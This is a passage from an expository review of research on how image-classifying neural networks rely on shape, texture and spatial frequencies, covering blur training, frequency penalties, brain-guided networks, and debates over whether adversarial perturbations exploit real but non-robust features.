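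Kim and colleagues also object to restricting a network's answer to the classes in the test. If its top answer is "rabbit", which is not one of those classes, the recorded answer may be "cat", and the network gets credit for a shape it did not recognise. With this restriction, the convolutional networks they tested named the shape in 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 30%, on average. With all labels allowed, they named the shape in 4% and the texture in 21%. Shape bias calculated from these averages is 40% with the restriction and 16% without it, so removing the restriction makes the networks look more biased towards texture.

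Their own test presents each cue separately, using 6,000 images from 20 classes, half of them easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and half by texture, such as strawberries. Each image scores $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking, and the test averages these scores instead of counting correct answers. A correct label in second place scores 0.5 and one in hundredth place 0.01. For a standard ResNet-50, 49% of the score came from texture, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images.

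The two tests also give different results for adversarial training. On the cue-conflict images, it increased the preference for shape more than methods designed to do so, but it had no significant effect in the new test. Kim and colleagues regard the new result as more sensible because adversarial training isn't meant to teach shape. But matching the researchers' expectations is limited evidence that a test is correct. The new images contain no conflict, and the two scores come from different classes, so the test measures how well a network can use each cue alone. It doesn't measure which cue the network prefers when they conflict, or how much it relies on either one in an ordinary photograph.

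### Which conclusions survive

In stylised cue-conflict images, ImageNet networks of the 2010s often follow texture, while people usually follow shape. Both findings hold up, but the size of the difference is much less certain because it depends on where the texture appears, how recognisable it is and which answers are counted.

Convolutional networks do not prefer texture by design. Geirhos and colleagues concluded this in 2018, after a network of the same design learned to follow shape from repainted photographs, and later training experiments support them. Baker and colleagues' claim that networks have no access to global shape is too strong. The standard ResNet-50 lost 17% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled nine large pieces of a photograph, which suggests that it uses the arrangement of the pieces. Baker and colleagues' narrower finding, that networks can depend on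 local edges where people use the overall outline, fits the later evidence well.

Researchers have not settled whether texture or local shape matters more to these networks in ordinary photographs. Blur damages both, while shuffling damages shape at several scales and adds new edges. A better test would compare pictures that have sharp outlines but no fine texture with pictures that have blurred outlines but intact texture, and would have people classify both sets too. The bilateral filter comes close to producing the first set, and the standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on pictures filtered this way.

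## Training networks to rely on different frequencies

Most of the evidence so far compares networks that have already been trained. Those that resist adversarial perturbations, for example, tend to be more sensitive to low frequencies, but this sensitivity may be a side effect of whatever made them robust rather than the cause of their robustness. To find out which, researchers have to change how much a network relies on certain frequencies and see what else changes.

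If reliance on high frequencies causes fragile recognition, reducing that reliance should make a network more robust, and a larger reduction should usually help more. If the reliance is only a by-product of something else, reducing it will leave the network about as fragile as before.

### Do robust networks prefer low frequencies?

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, measured which frequencies networks rely on by using hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. Suppose the low frequencies come from a photograph of a dog and the high frequencies from one of a truck. If the boundary between low and high is set at a very low frequency, nearly all of the image comes from the truck photograph, and a network labels it "truck". As the boundary rises,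 the label "dog" becomes more likely. A network that relies more on low frequencies reaches the point where both labels are equally likely at a lower boundary.

One of their networks learned to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs while also imitating a mouse's primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process images. Pictures that produced similar activity in the mouse had to produce similar activity in the network. Its answers switched at about 5.9 cycles per image, compared with 8.4 for an ordinary network, and the smallest perturbation that could fool it was on average 2.3 times as large as for the ordinary network. Nine other networks trained to resist perturbations or image damage also relied more on low frequencies. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that units in robust networks prefer spatial frequencies closer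 to those that neurons in monkey V1 prefer.

A network trained with recordings from monkeys fits the pattern less well. The smallest perturbation that could fool it was 37% larger than for its ordinary counterpart, but its frequency preference barely changed. The frequency that splits a perturbation's power in half fell by 3%, compared with 29% for the mouse network. Li and colleagues suspect that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency.

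They then placed a fixed blur in front of a network and trained it on CIFAR-10 with the blur in place. The blur halved the strength of waves at 4 cycles per image and removed almost everything above 11. The network still classified about 90% of ordinary photographs correctly and was about as robust as the specially trained networks. Both weaker and stronger blurs made it worse at handling damaged images.

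This shows that blocking high frequencies can protect a network, but the blur also weakens an attack directly. It reduces a wave of 8 cycles per image to about 6% of its height before the wave reaches the part of the network that learns. The result therefore doesn't establish whether a network that received unblurred photographs but had learned to prefer low frequencies would be equally robust.

### Training on blurred photographs

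Another approach is to change the training images while keeping the network's architecture the same. Jang and Tong (2024) suspected in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* that networks rely too heavily on high frequencies because they train almost entirely on sharp photographs.

They trained eight convolutional network designs on greyscale ImageNet photographs, making three versions of each. One trained only on sharp photographs. The "weak-blur" version trained on 69% sharp photographs and mostly slightly blurred ones for the rest, which approximates how often things are out of focus in daily life. For the "strong-blur" version, each photograph was equally likely to have a blur of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels.

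Training with strong blur made the networks' units respond most to lower frequencies. On cue-conflict images, the share of shape answers rose to over 60%. Accuracy improved on 14 of 19 kinds of image damage, including several kinds of random noise that were not in the training images. It did not improve on fog, snow, frost or reduced contrast, which is what one would expect from a shift towards low frequencies.

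In Jang and Tong's study, training on blur also helped with noise, but the blur-trained network in the 2018 comparison with people failed on noisy images. That network had trained only on blurred images, whereas Jang and Tong mixed sharp images with several strengths of blur.

The networks remained easy to fool with adversarial perturbations. Accuracy under attack rose from 13.6% to 19.6% in one test and from 4.5% to 12.0% in another, but even the strong-blur networks mislabelled at least four fifths of the attacked images.

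Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, found narrower benefits. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on 16 classes with a 4-pixel blur on half of the photographs, and compared it with 170 people who classified pictures online. The network became about as tolerant of blur as people. But its shape bias rose only slightly, and it still did worse than people on pictures containing only a band of high frequencies.

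Blur training also did not help networks use the overall arrangement of an object's parts. When grey squares cover alternate tiles of a picture, people lose little accuracy, because the visible tiles still show where the parts are. Ordinary networks lose much more, and blur-trained networks did no better.

The amount of blur may explain why the two studies disagree about shape bias. Jang and Tong's weak-blur networks also gained little shape bias, and their strong-blur networks trained on blurs twice as wide as the 4-pixel blur Yoshihara and colleagues used. But the studies also used different networks and classes, which could also explain the disagreement.

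Yoshihara and colleagues also tested whether blur tolerance learned on some classes carries over to others. They left out the blurred pictures of one class during training, so the network might see blurred cats and trucks but only sharp dogs. It then recognised 19% of blurred pictures from the missing class, compared with 78% from the other classes. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. When they left out the blurred pictures of eight classes, accuracy on those classes fell to 5%.

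The network may have learned to handle blur separately for each class, or it may have learned to use blur as a cue to the label. If no blurred picture in training is ever a dog, blur becomes evidence against "dog", and a network could mislabel blurred dogs even if its features were perfectly general. The network's internal activity gives some support to the second explanation. When only one class lacked blurred pictures in training, the sharp and blurred versions of a picture from that class produced nearly as similar activity as they did for the other classes.

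### Blur first, sharp later

Babies see poorly at birth, but their vision becomes nearly as sharp as an adult's within a few years. Some researchers have suggested that this order matters because early blur could force the visual system to learn overall shape before it can detect detail.

Starting training with blurred images has done little by itself to help networks recognise blurred objects. Yoshihara and colleagues began with a 4-pixel blur and reduced it in steps until the images were sharp, but the resulting network was hardly more tolerant of blur than an ordinary one. *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* reports that a network trained in this order did no better on the most heavily filtered images than one never trained on filtered images. A network trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp images throughout beat people on the most heavily filtered images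 by about 10%. Jang and Tong had earlier found that a network quickly loses the ability to recognise blurred objects once it can reduce its errors further by using fine detail.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) had much more success by imitating development more fully. They combined measurements of how sharpness of vision, sensitivity to contrast and colour vision mature, and altered the training images to match. The networks relied heavily on shape, recognised abstract shapes better than earlier systems, and were more resistant to image damage and adversarial attacks.

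Blur was only one of the three changes, so the move from blurred to sharp images may not explain these gains. Frequency could also matter through contrast sensitivity, which varies with spatial frequency.

*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) trained networks on unlabelled videos of objects, using separate training sequences for colour, sharpness and the smooth way scenes change over time. Each sequence alone made the networks more robust to image damage. Only one of them progresses from blurred to sharp images, so a change in which frequencies the networks rely on probably doesn't explain all of these gains.

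### Penalising sensitivity to chosen frequencies

Blurring the training images changes a network's input in many ways at once. Krishnamachari and colleagues' Fourier-sensitivity regulariser acts more directly on the network's sensitivity to different frequencies, and it requires no filtered images. A regulariser is a term added to the quantity that training minimises, to penalise an unwanted property of the network.

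The penalty uses the same measure of sensitivity as their earlier comparison of datasets, the Fourier transform of the gradient (how fast the network's error changes with each pixel). If $P_k$ is the share of the gradient's power in the ring of waves with $k$ cycles per image, then a network trained to favour low frequencies minimises

$$\text{classification error} + \lambda \sum_{k > N/6} P_k$$

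where $N$ is the width of the image in pixels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For CIFAR-10, the sum covers everything above about 5 cycles. If 80% of the power lies there and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the penalty adds 0.4 to the total. Other versions penalise everything outside the middle or high range, and one rewards an even spread.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent for a 50-layer residual network. Every network trained on unfiltered photographs.

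| Frequencies favoured | Unfiltered | Up to 11 cycles kept | Up to 5 cycles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.9 | 78.1 | 18.6 |
| Low | 87.1 | 86.2 | 78.3 |
| Middle | 90.6 | 86.3 | 46.2 |
| High | 93.5 | 76.4 | 25.1 |
| Even spread | 87.9 | 85.0 | 45.0 |

With Jo and Bengio's cut-off of 11 cycles, the network that favours low frequencies lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, while the ordinary network lost almost 17. With a cut-off of 5 cycles, the low-frequency network scored 78.3% and the ordinary network 18.6%.

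The middle-frequency network relies most on frequencies from about 5 to 11 cycles. It did as well as the low-frequency network when the filter kept that range, but much worse when the filter removed it. The damage therefore depends on whether the filter removes the frequencies a network has learned to use. Training on filtered images, as Jo and Bengio did with their combined set, could also have taught a network to handle the filter's ripples, but these networks had no such training.

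But favouring low frequencies lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs by almost 8 points, which suggests that high frequencies carry useful information about small pictures. On larger photographs from 25 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 84.4%, and accuracy with only 20 cycles kept rose from 54.2% to 67.8%.

The effect on other kinds of damage is harder to attribute to frequency. A strong low-frequency penalty raised accuracy on out-of-focus ImageNet photographs from 59.2% to 71.5%, as expected. But at half that strength, all four versions of the penalty improved accuracy on those photographs at least slightly, including the one that favours high frequencies. The even-spread version did best, and also raised accuracy on fog from 44.6% to 59.7% and on undamaged photographs from 84.6% to 88.5%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from penalising the gradient at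 all, whatever frequencies the penalty favours.

Krishnamachari and colleagues also cut CIFAR-10 photographs into four squares and shuffled them. Accuracy fell to 43.2% for the low-frequency network and 66.5% for the ordinary one. They take this as a sign that the low-frequency network relies more on the overall arrangement. But accuracy fell almost as far, to 46.8%, for the middle-frequency network, which they had trained to be insensitive to the lowest frequencies. Sensitivity to the false edges between the squares could explain part of both results.

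The penalty is also limited as a defense against adversarial attacks, because it depends on each frequency's share of the network's sensitivity and not on the total. A network could lower the penalty by becoming more sensitive to low frequencies without becoming less sensitive to high ones.

### Networks guided by brain recordings

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether frequency reliance explains adversarial robustness. It started with networks that an earlier project had trained both to classify photographs and to imitate human brain activity. Each network's last layer before the answer had to match scans of one of seven visual areas. Networks matched to later areas, which respond to whole objects, resisted adversarial attacks better than those matched to early areas.

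The researchers estimated which frequencies each network relied on by computing adversarial perturbations against it and measuring the share of the perturbations' power in each frequency band. They then used rank correlation to compare the change in each share, relative to an ordinary network, with the gain in robustness. The correlation is 1 if both measures put the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

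| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The 28-to-56 band is the "human channel", where noise most disrupts people's recognition of objects. The correlations are limited evidence that guided networks are robust because they use the same frequencies as people. They come from only ten networks, including controls trained with random or mismatched brain signals. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so a rise in one band forces a fall elsewhere.

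Shao and colleagues therefore trained new networks towards particular bands, using a method called phase scrambling. It keeps the strength of every wave in a photograph but shifts the waves outside the chosen band to random positions. The new phase of each wave is

$$\phi' = \text{angle}\left(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)e^{i\phi_r}\right)$$

where $\phi$ is its original phase and $\phi_r$ a random one. The mask $M$ is 1 where the phase should stay the same and 0 where it should be random, with values in between for a gradual transition.

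The row of eight pixels from earlier shows why this changes what a network learns. Its fast wave started bright for "cat" and dark for "dog", so the label determined whether the alternating sum was +80 or −80. If we flip the wave at random in each training row, the sum is still +80 or −80, but its sign no longer predicts the label, and a classifier has to find another cue, such as the slow wave. Filtering out the fast wave would only have made it unavailable, without penalizing the classifier for relying on it whenever it was present.

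The researchers scrambled 30% or 50% of the training photographs and left the test photographs intact. For each condition, they trained an 18-layer residual network five times to sort photographs into 50 ImageNet classes.

Training towards the human channel raised reliance on that band but lowered robustness, and a stronger version of this training lowered it further. Training towards low frequencies left robustness unchanged or raised it slightly. The methods section describes all the frequency-trained networks as comparable to or worse than the ordinary one, so any gains were small. Training towards both bands brought the frequency profile closest to that of the guided networks, but also lowered robustness.

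In a separate comparison with training matched to the guided networks, the two low-frequency networks shifted their reliance toward low frequencies two to four times as far as the guided networks did. One was no more robust than any of the guided networks. The other was only as robust as a guided network whose reliance on low frequencies had barely changed. If low-frequency reliance were the main reason for the guided networks' robustness, the larger shift should have produced at least as large a gain in robustness.

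The frequency-trained networks also did not become much more like the brain. Shao and colleagues compared which pairs of pictures produced similar activity in the networks and in one person's brain scans. Most of the frequency-trained networks matched the brain about as well as an ordinary network did, and all matched it much less closely than the guided networks in the early and middle visual areas. The researchers conclude that the guided networks' shift in frequencies is probably a consequence of learning brain-like representations rather than the main reason for their robustness. They suggest looking instead at how cleanly a network separates its classes internally.

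Training networks to rely on the human channel also involves scrambling the lowest frequencies, which slightly weakens the evidence against that channel. In another experiment, scrambling only the lowest frequencies lowered robustness more than scrambling only the human channel did. The networks could therefore have become less robust because they lost reliable low frequencies rather than because they used the human channel more. Training towards both bands has the same problem, since each scrambled photograph kept only one of the two intact.

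Phase scrambling is also a crude way to change a network because it biases the whole network, while the brain contains neurons tuned to many different frequencies. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that frequency preferences built into a network's structure might have a different effect.

### Cause, part-cause or by-product

A network's reliance on particular frequencies is one cause of the failures that Jo and Bengio measured with their radial filter. When Krishnamachari and colleagues changed this reliance, without showing the network any filtered images, the failures nearly disappeared. Gaussian-noise training helped so little with filtered images because it shifts a network's sensitivity only slightly towards low frequencies.

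The frequencies that reach a network at least partly determine whether it prefers shape or texture, and changing them can shift that preference without retraining. When Wolff and colleagues put a 3-pixel blur in front of an ordinary 101-layer residual network, its shape bias reached 0.80, about the level that training on stylised images had produced. But Yoshihara and colleagues' experiment with grey squares suggests that a network can tolerate blur as well as people do and still make poor use of an object's overall arrangement.

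Adversarial robustness depends least on frequency. Blur training and low-frequency scrambling both improved it somewhat, so reliance on high frequencies probably contributes to adversarial vulnerability. But in the brain-guided networks, most of the shift in frequencies looks like a by-product. A more decisive test would be to guide a network with brain recordings while holding its frequency sensitivity fixed, using a penalty like Krishnamachari and colleagues'. If the network still became just as robust, the shift would not be necessary for robustness.

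## Does sensitivity to filtering show that a network lacks concepts?

A network's reliance on particular frequencies causes many of its errors on low-pass images. Jo and Bengio drew a larger conclusion from such errors, that the networks had not learned high-level concepts such as "dog" or "truck". Their argument comes down to five steps:

1. Filtering preserves the concept, because people recognise the objects in the filtered images almost exactly as well as before.
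2. A network that had learned the concept would classify the filtered images about as well as the originals.
3. Networks make many more errors on the filtered images.
4. So the networks have not learned the concept.
5. They still classify about 95% of ordinary test images correctly, so they must rely on surface statistics that the training and test images share.

Jo and Bengio state the first and third steps but leave the second implicit. Without the second step, the errors would not be evidence about whether the network has concepts.

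### How well the premises hold up

The third step is secure. Krishnamachari and colleagues found nearly the same drop in accuracy with a filter of the same radius.

The first premise is plausible, but Jo and Bengio did not test it with people. They write that recognisability "guarantees" that the two sets of images share the same concepts, yet people lose accuracy under stronger blur. The argument could rest on a weaker premise, that the filtered images still contain enough information to name the object. Their results support this version well, since a network trained on low-pass images made few errors on new low-pass images.

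But the weaker premise makes the second step harder to defend. That step would now require anyone who has a concept to recognise the object whenever the image contains enough information. People don't meet that standard, as Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 test with blurred photographs showed.

A more sensible version is that a network with the concept would lose no more accuracy than people do. Testing this requires human data and a comparison between networks and people, which Jo and Bengio themselves call unfair. They can consistently use people to judge whether the images are recognisable while refusing to use them as a benchmark for networks, but then they have no benchmark for how well a network with concepts should do.

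Jo and Bengio say when two sets of images share concepts, but they also don't define what it means for a network to have a concept. If it just means naming dogs correctly after every change that people tolerate, the second step is true by definition, and the conclusion adds little to the error rates. If it means having some internal representation of dogs, the error rates are evidence about that representation, but they may have other explanations.

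### A concept among other cues

The most obvious alternative is that the network has the concept but also uses other cues. Someone who knows their colleagues well may still recognise them across a car park partly by their coats. When the weather warms up and the coats come off, they will make some mistakes, even though they still know their colleagues just as well.

In Jo and Bengio's main result, the network trained on ordinary photographs still labelled most of the low-pass images correctly, which means that much of what it had learned still worked on filtered images. Networks can also contain information that their answers don't reveal. Hermann and colleagues could read an object's shape from the internal activity of networks whose answers rarely matched that shape.

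The best reply comes from tests with stronger filters. When Krishnamachari and colleagues kept only waves of up to 5 cycles per image, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while a network of the same design, trained to favour low frequencies, still classified most of the pictures correctly. If the ordinary network had a usable concept of a dog, it should have been able to rely on it once the fine detail was gone, but it had almost nothing else to rely on.

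This is a serious problem for the objection, which could still hold if the filter misled the network as well as removing a cue. A smooth picture might resemble sky, for example, and so count strongly towards "airplane", outweighing whatever the network had learned about dogs. The 2018 finding was that networks' answers narrow to a few classes as distortions get stronger. That fits this explanation, but it also fits a network that has no concept and gives a default answer.

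Another reply is that concepts should work in new circumstances. Geirhos and colleagues' network with mixed training failed on a new kind of noise that people handled much better. This is probably the best evidence for Jo and Bengio's view, but later networks transferred better, so the failure isn't inevitable.

It is hard to tell from a failure to transfer whether a network lacks a concept, even one with an exact definition. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, trained a 50-layer residual network to judge whether a picture contained a closed outline. Each picture had one main outline of three to nine straight segments, either closed or open, surrounded by stray lines. The network was right on 99.95% of new pictures, and people on 88.4%.

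The researchers then tested the same network on 15 variants without retraining it. It did well on most curved outlines, on outlines with more sides, and on pictures without the stray lines. Its accuracy fell to about chance when they changed the width or colour of the lines. People scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black.

In the main text, Funke and colleagues write that the failures suggest the network solves the task in a different way, but that it is equally difficult to prove that it lacks the concept of "closed". In one figure caption, they make the stronger claim that the network never learned the concept.

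The researchers also looked for the cue that the network might have used instead. A second network, which could use only evidence from patches 33 pixels wide, scored close to 90%. It relied on short segments with a loose end, which occurred only in open outlines because all the stray lines in the training pictures were longer. But the original network still did well on pictures where this cue was unreliable, so it must have used something else, which the researchers never identified.

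A failure to transfer therefore makes it more likely that a network lacks a concept, but doesn't prove it. The evidence is much stronger if researchers can identify another cue the network relied on and show that it accounts for the errors. Krishnamachari and colleagues largely did this for low-pass filtering. When they reduced a network's sensitivity to high frequencies, the errors nearly disappeared. This shows that the ordinary network relied on those frequencies, but leaves open whether it used them in place of a concept or alongside one.

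### Better concepts or weaker eyes?

People may also cope with filtering because their eyes pass on little of the missing detail, as Wolff and colleagues suggested for brief glimpses.

Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), gives a general form of this worry. He draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, a fluent speaker who gets lost in a long, tangled sentence still knows the grammar but has run out of working memory.

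Developmental psychologists rely on the distinction constantly. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know something about gravity but to lack the motor control to show it. The distinction can also help confirm a difference in competence between species. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some signs but no grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing competence than a chimpanzee's failure to speak.

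Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and networks fairer:

- **Give networks human limits.** Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks, then searched for changes to a picture of a cat that would make them all answer "dog". The changes they found also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
- **Give people the networks' limits.** Some images look like meaningless patterns to people, while networks label them "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the networks' own labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
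- **Fit the task to each.** Ullman and colleagues had cropped photographs until people could barely recognise them, and found that people's accuracy then collapsed with one more small cut, by 71 percentage points on average. Networks lost only 14 points on the same crops. When Funke and colleagues let a network select its own crops, its confidence in the right answer collapsed just as sharply, by 99 points.

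Firestone also describes a difference between people and networks that seemed to remain even under careful comparison. Nine convolutional networks had failed to learn to tell whether two shapes in a picture were the same, on one problem even after a million training examples. People needed about six examples. But within months, Funke and colleagues reported that a larger network, first trained on ImageNet, could solve such problems after 28,000 examples. The conclusion that networks lacked this ability, though carefully argued, had depended on which networks the researchers tested. People still need far fewer examples, though they have had a lifetime of practice.

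Jo and Bengio's own table illustrates the point about eyes. The network trained only on low-pass images did about equally well on ordinary and low-pass photographs, because it had never had the chance to depend on what the filter removed. By the standard of the second step, it seems to have learned the concept. But nobody would credit it with better concepts than the other networks, especially since it made far more errors on the randomly filtered images.

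How much the eye protects people on these images depends on how large the images appear. People see the removed waves very well at the size Geirhos and colleagues used in the laboratory, but would see them much less well from several times as far away. The objection is therefore strong for thumbnails and brief glimpses, but weak for a picture that someone can study at a comfortable size.

The explanation based on people's eyes is even weaker for the random filter, which deletes coarse waves as well as fine ones. If people cope well with that filter, their eyes can't be the main reason.

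A fair test would first measure how well people name the objects in the filtered and unfiltered images, at a stated size and viewing time and with the same choice of labels as the networks. For some of the networks, researchers should pass every training and test image through a filter that imitates human contrast sensitivity. They should also train a network on the filtered images themselves, to estimate how much information is left. Past experience is the hardest thing to equalise, because researchers can't reproduce a person's childhood experience in a network or remove its effects from a person.

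Without human data, researchers can easily overestimate how well people would do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring a machine or an animal against an inflated picture of human ability. Jo and Bengio may have shown this bias when they described recognition of their filtered images as "extremely robust to the human eye". People misclassify about 6% of CIFAR-10 images even without filtering.

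### Features that work but look like noise

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that a network should ignore the cues that people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) question that assumption in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that a classifier's task is to predict labels, and that for this task a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other pattern that predicts the labels equally well.

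They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$ of small changes:

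$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature does predict the label, but a tiny change to the image can reverse that prediction.

Suppose the eight-pixel "cat" rows contain a slow wave of height 40 and a fast wave of height 10, and the "dog" rows contain both waves upside down. Each wave then predicts the label perfectly and scores 1 on the first measure. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 20 can turn the fast wave upside down, which lowers its score from 1 to −1, so the fast wave is a non-robust feature. The slow wave is robust because the worst such attack only shrinks it from 40 to about 16, which leaves its score at 0.4.

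Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether real photographs contain useful features of the fragile kind, and whether networks would learn them. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a new class for it, say "cat".
2. Compute a small adversarial perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the photograph "cat".
3. Relabel the altered photograph "cat". A person sees a dog with the wrong label.
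4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

One version assigned the new class at random, and the other used a fixed rule, so that every dog got the same new label. The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary test photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
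|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

A person who learned the classes from these training sets would do terribly on the test. The fixed rule gives the most striking result, because the visible features in its training images all suggest the wrong class. If all dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns to recognise dogs by their visible features will call every dog in the test a cat. Such a network should score close to zero, well below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it classified a large share of the test photographs by the hidden patterns, even though the visible ones suggested a different class.

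The random version has a small flaw, which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations add a little robust evidence for the new class, and that a network can get a small part of its accuracy from this alone. Such leakage is much less likely to explain the fixed-rule result, because there the strong visible evidence would lead the network to the wrong class.

The experiment supports Jo and Bengio in one respect. They had argued that a network could do well on a test set without learning anything that people would recognise as the object, and the network in this experiment does at least moderately well that way. Non-robust features also meet the definition of surface statistics.

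The disagreement is about whether the hidden patterns are "superficial". If they predict what a photograph shows, a network that uses them has learned something true about the photographs, even if it isn't what people wanted it to learn. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial vulnerability a human-centred phenomenon and suggest that researchers who want networks to rely on the features people use will have to build that preference into training.

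But the experiment tests prediction only within one collection. The new network's test photographs came from the same source as the photographs used to make its training set, so both share any accidental patterns in that collection. The texture of fur counts as "useful" in this sense, but so would the metal token that identified the hospital in the X-rays.

### Do these features work for other learning methods?

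In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a network learned the hidden patterns from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a real feature should help no matter how the network learns. They compared ordinary training with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion models learn to remove noise.

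Researchers made one training set with mainly the robust features of an image collection and another with mainly the non-robust ones. After training networks with each method, they fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activity and measured its accuracy as a percentage of the same method's accuracy on the original images. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79.1% of the original accuracy with every method, while non-robust features kept only 30.7% with the worst method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection, non-robust features kept 64.5% with ordinary training but only 14.1% with a diffusion model.

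Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning. They compare these features to a "backdoor", a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a label.

The results are weaker evidence against non-robust features than the paper's title suggests. With contrastive learning, these features kept 43.3% of the original accuracy on CIFAR-10. Contrastive networks scored around 78.5% on ordinary images elsewhere in the paper, which suggests an accuracy of about 34%, more than three times chance. If methods without labels miss these patterns, that need not count against the patterns, because such training does not reward a network for detecting a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting labels. The comparison with a backdoor is also limited, because nobody planted the patterns in the ordinary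 test photographs.

Still, the result somewhat weakens the case for calling the features real. A contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy using non-robust features extracted from another contrastive network, but a network trained in the ordinary way reached only 18.7% with them. Non-robust features seem to be specific to each training method, whereas robust features work for all of them.

### Shared patterns and individual flaws

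Some adversarial perturbations may not involve any feature of the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate perturbations that use non-robust features from those that exploit a flaw in one network. They trained four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random start, and measured how much a perturbation changed the copies' average output. They then divided that change by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies' output for the altered image is typical of the new class, and a score near 0 means their output hardly changes.

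When each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, between 23% and 64% of the successful perturbations on CIFAR-10 counted as flaws specific to one network, depending on the threshold the researchers used. When the limit was 8/255, almost none did. So very weak attacks often exploit one network's quirks, while stronger ones mostly use patterns that other networks have also learned.

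Two checks support the distinction. First, the researchers repeated the relabelling experiment with perturbations designed not to affect the copies. Networks trained on those images scored 7.8% with the fixed rule and 11.3% with random labels, which is about what guessing would give. With ordinary perturbations, the scores were 33.4% and 62.0%. Second, after a random crop, rotation or similar change, 86% of the images with perturbations of the individual kind went back to their correct label, while 95% of the ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong one.

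The copies had the same design, training images and training method as the attacked network, so a high score shows only that similar networks share the pattern. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that perturbations carry over well between network designs but poorly between learning methods.

Crawford and colleagues do dispute another conclusion drawn by Li and colleagues, that vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone. Li and colleagues had inferred this from finding that networks trained only on robust features were still easy to fool. Crawford and colleagues found that most of the successful attacks of size 8/255 on such a network used patterns that its copies shared. They think the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

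Jo and Bengio began with adversarial perturbations, which they took as a sign that networks depend on superficial cues. Some of the weakest perturbations don't show this, because they exploit a flaw in the network without changing those cues. The filtering results are better evidence of this dependence because the low-pass filter wasn't designed to defeat a particular network, and it hurt the performance of both the 92-layer and 200-layer networks.

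### Real pattern or artefact?

Networks may use patterns that predict labels but that people can't see. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that researchers have wrongly assumed such patterns must be either noise or real properties of the objects. They could also be artefacts created by recording or analysing the data. Artefacts can be very good predictors. For example, a lens flare in a photograph reveals where the light source is, even though there was no flare in the scene.

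The low-pass filter leaves ripples next to sharp edges in Jo and Bengio's images. Engineers call this the Gibbs phenomenon, and it is one of Buckner's examples. A program could locate an edge quite reliably from the bright band beside it, and would go wrong only if it mistook the band's brightness for the surface's.

A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds, for example, have an extra kind of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. Those contrasts are real and may matter a great deal to another bird.

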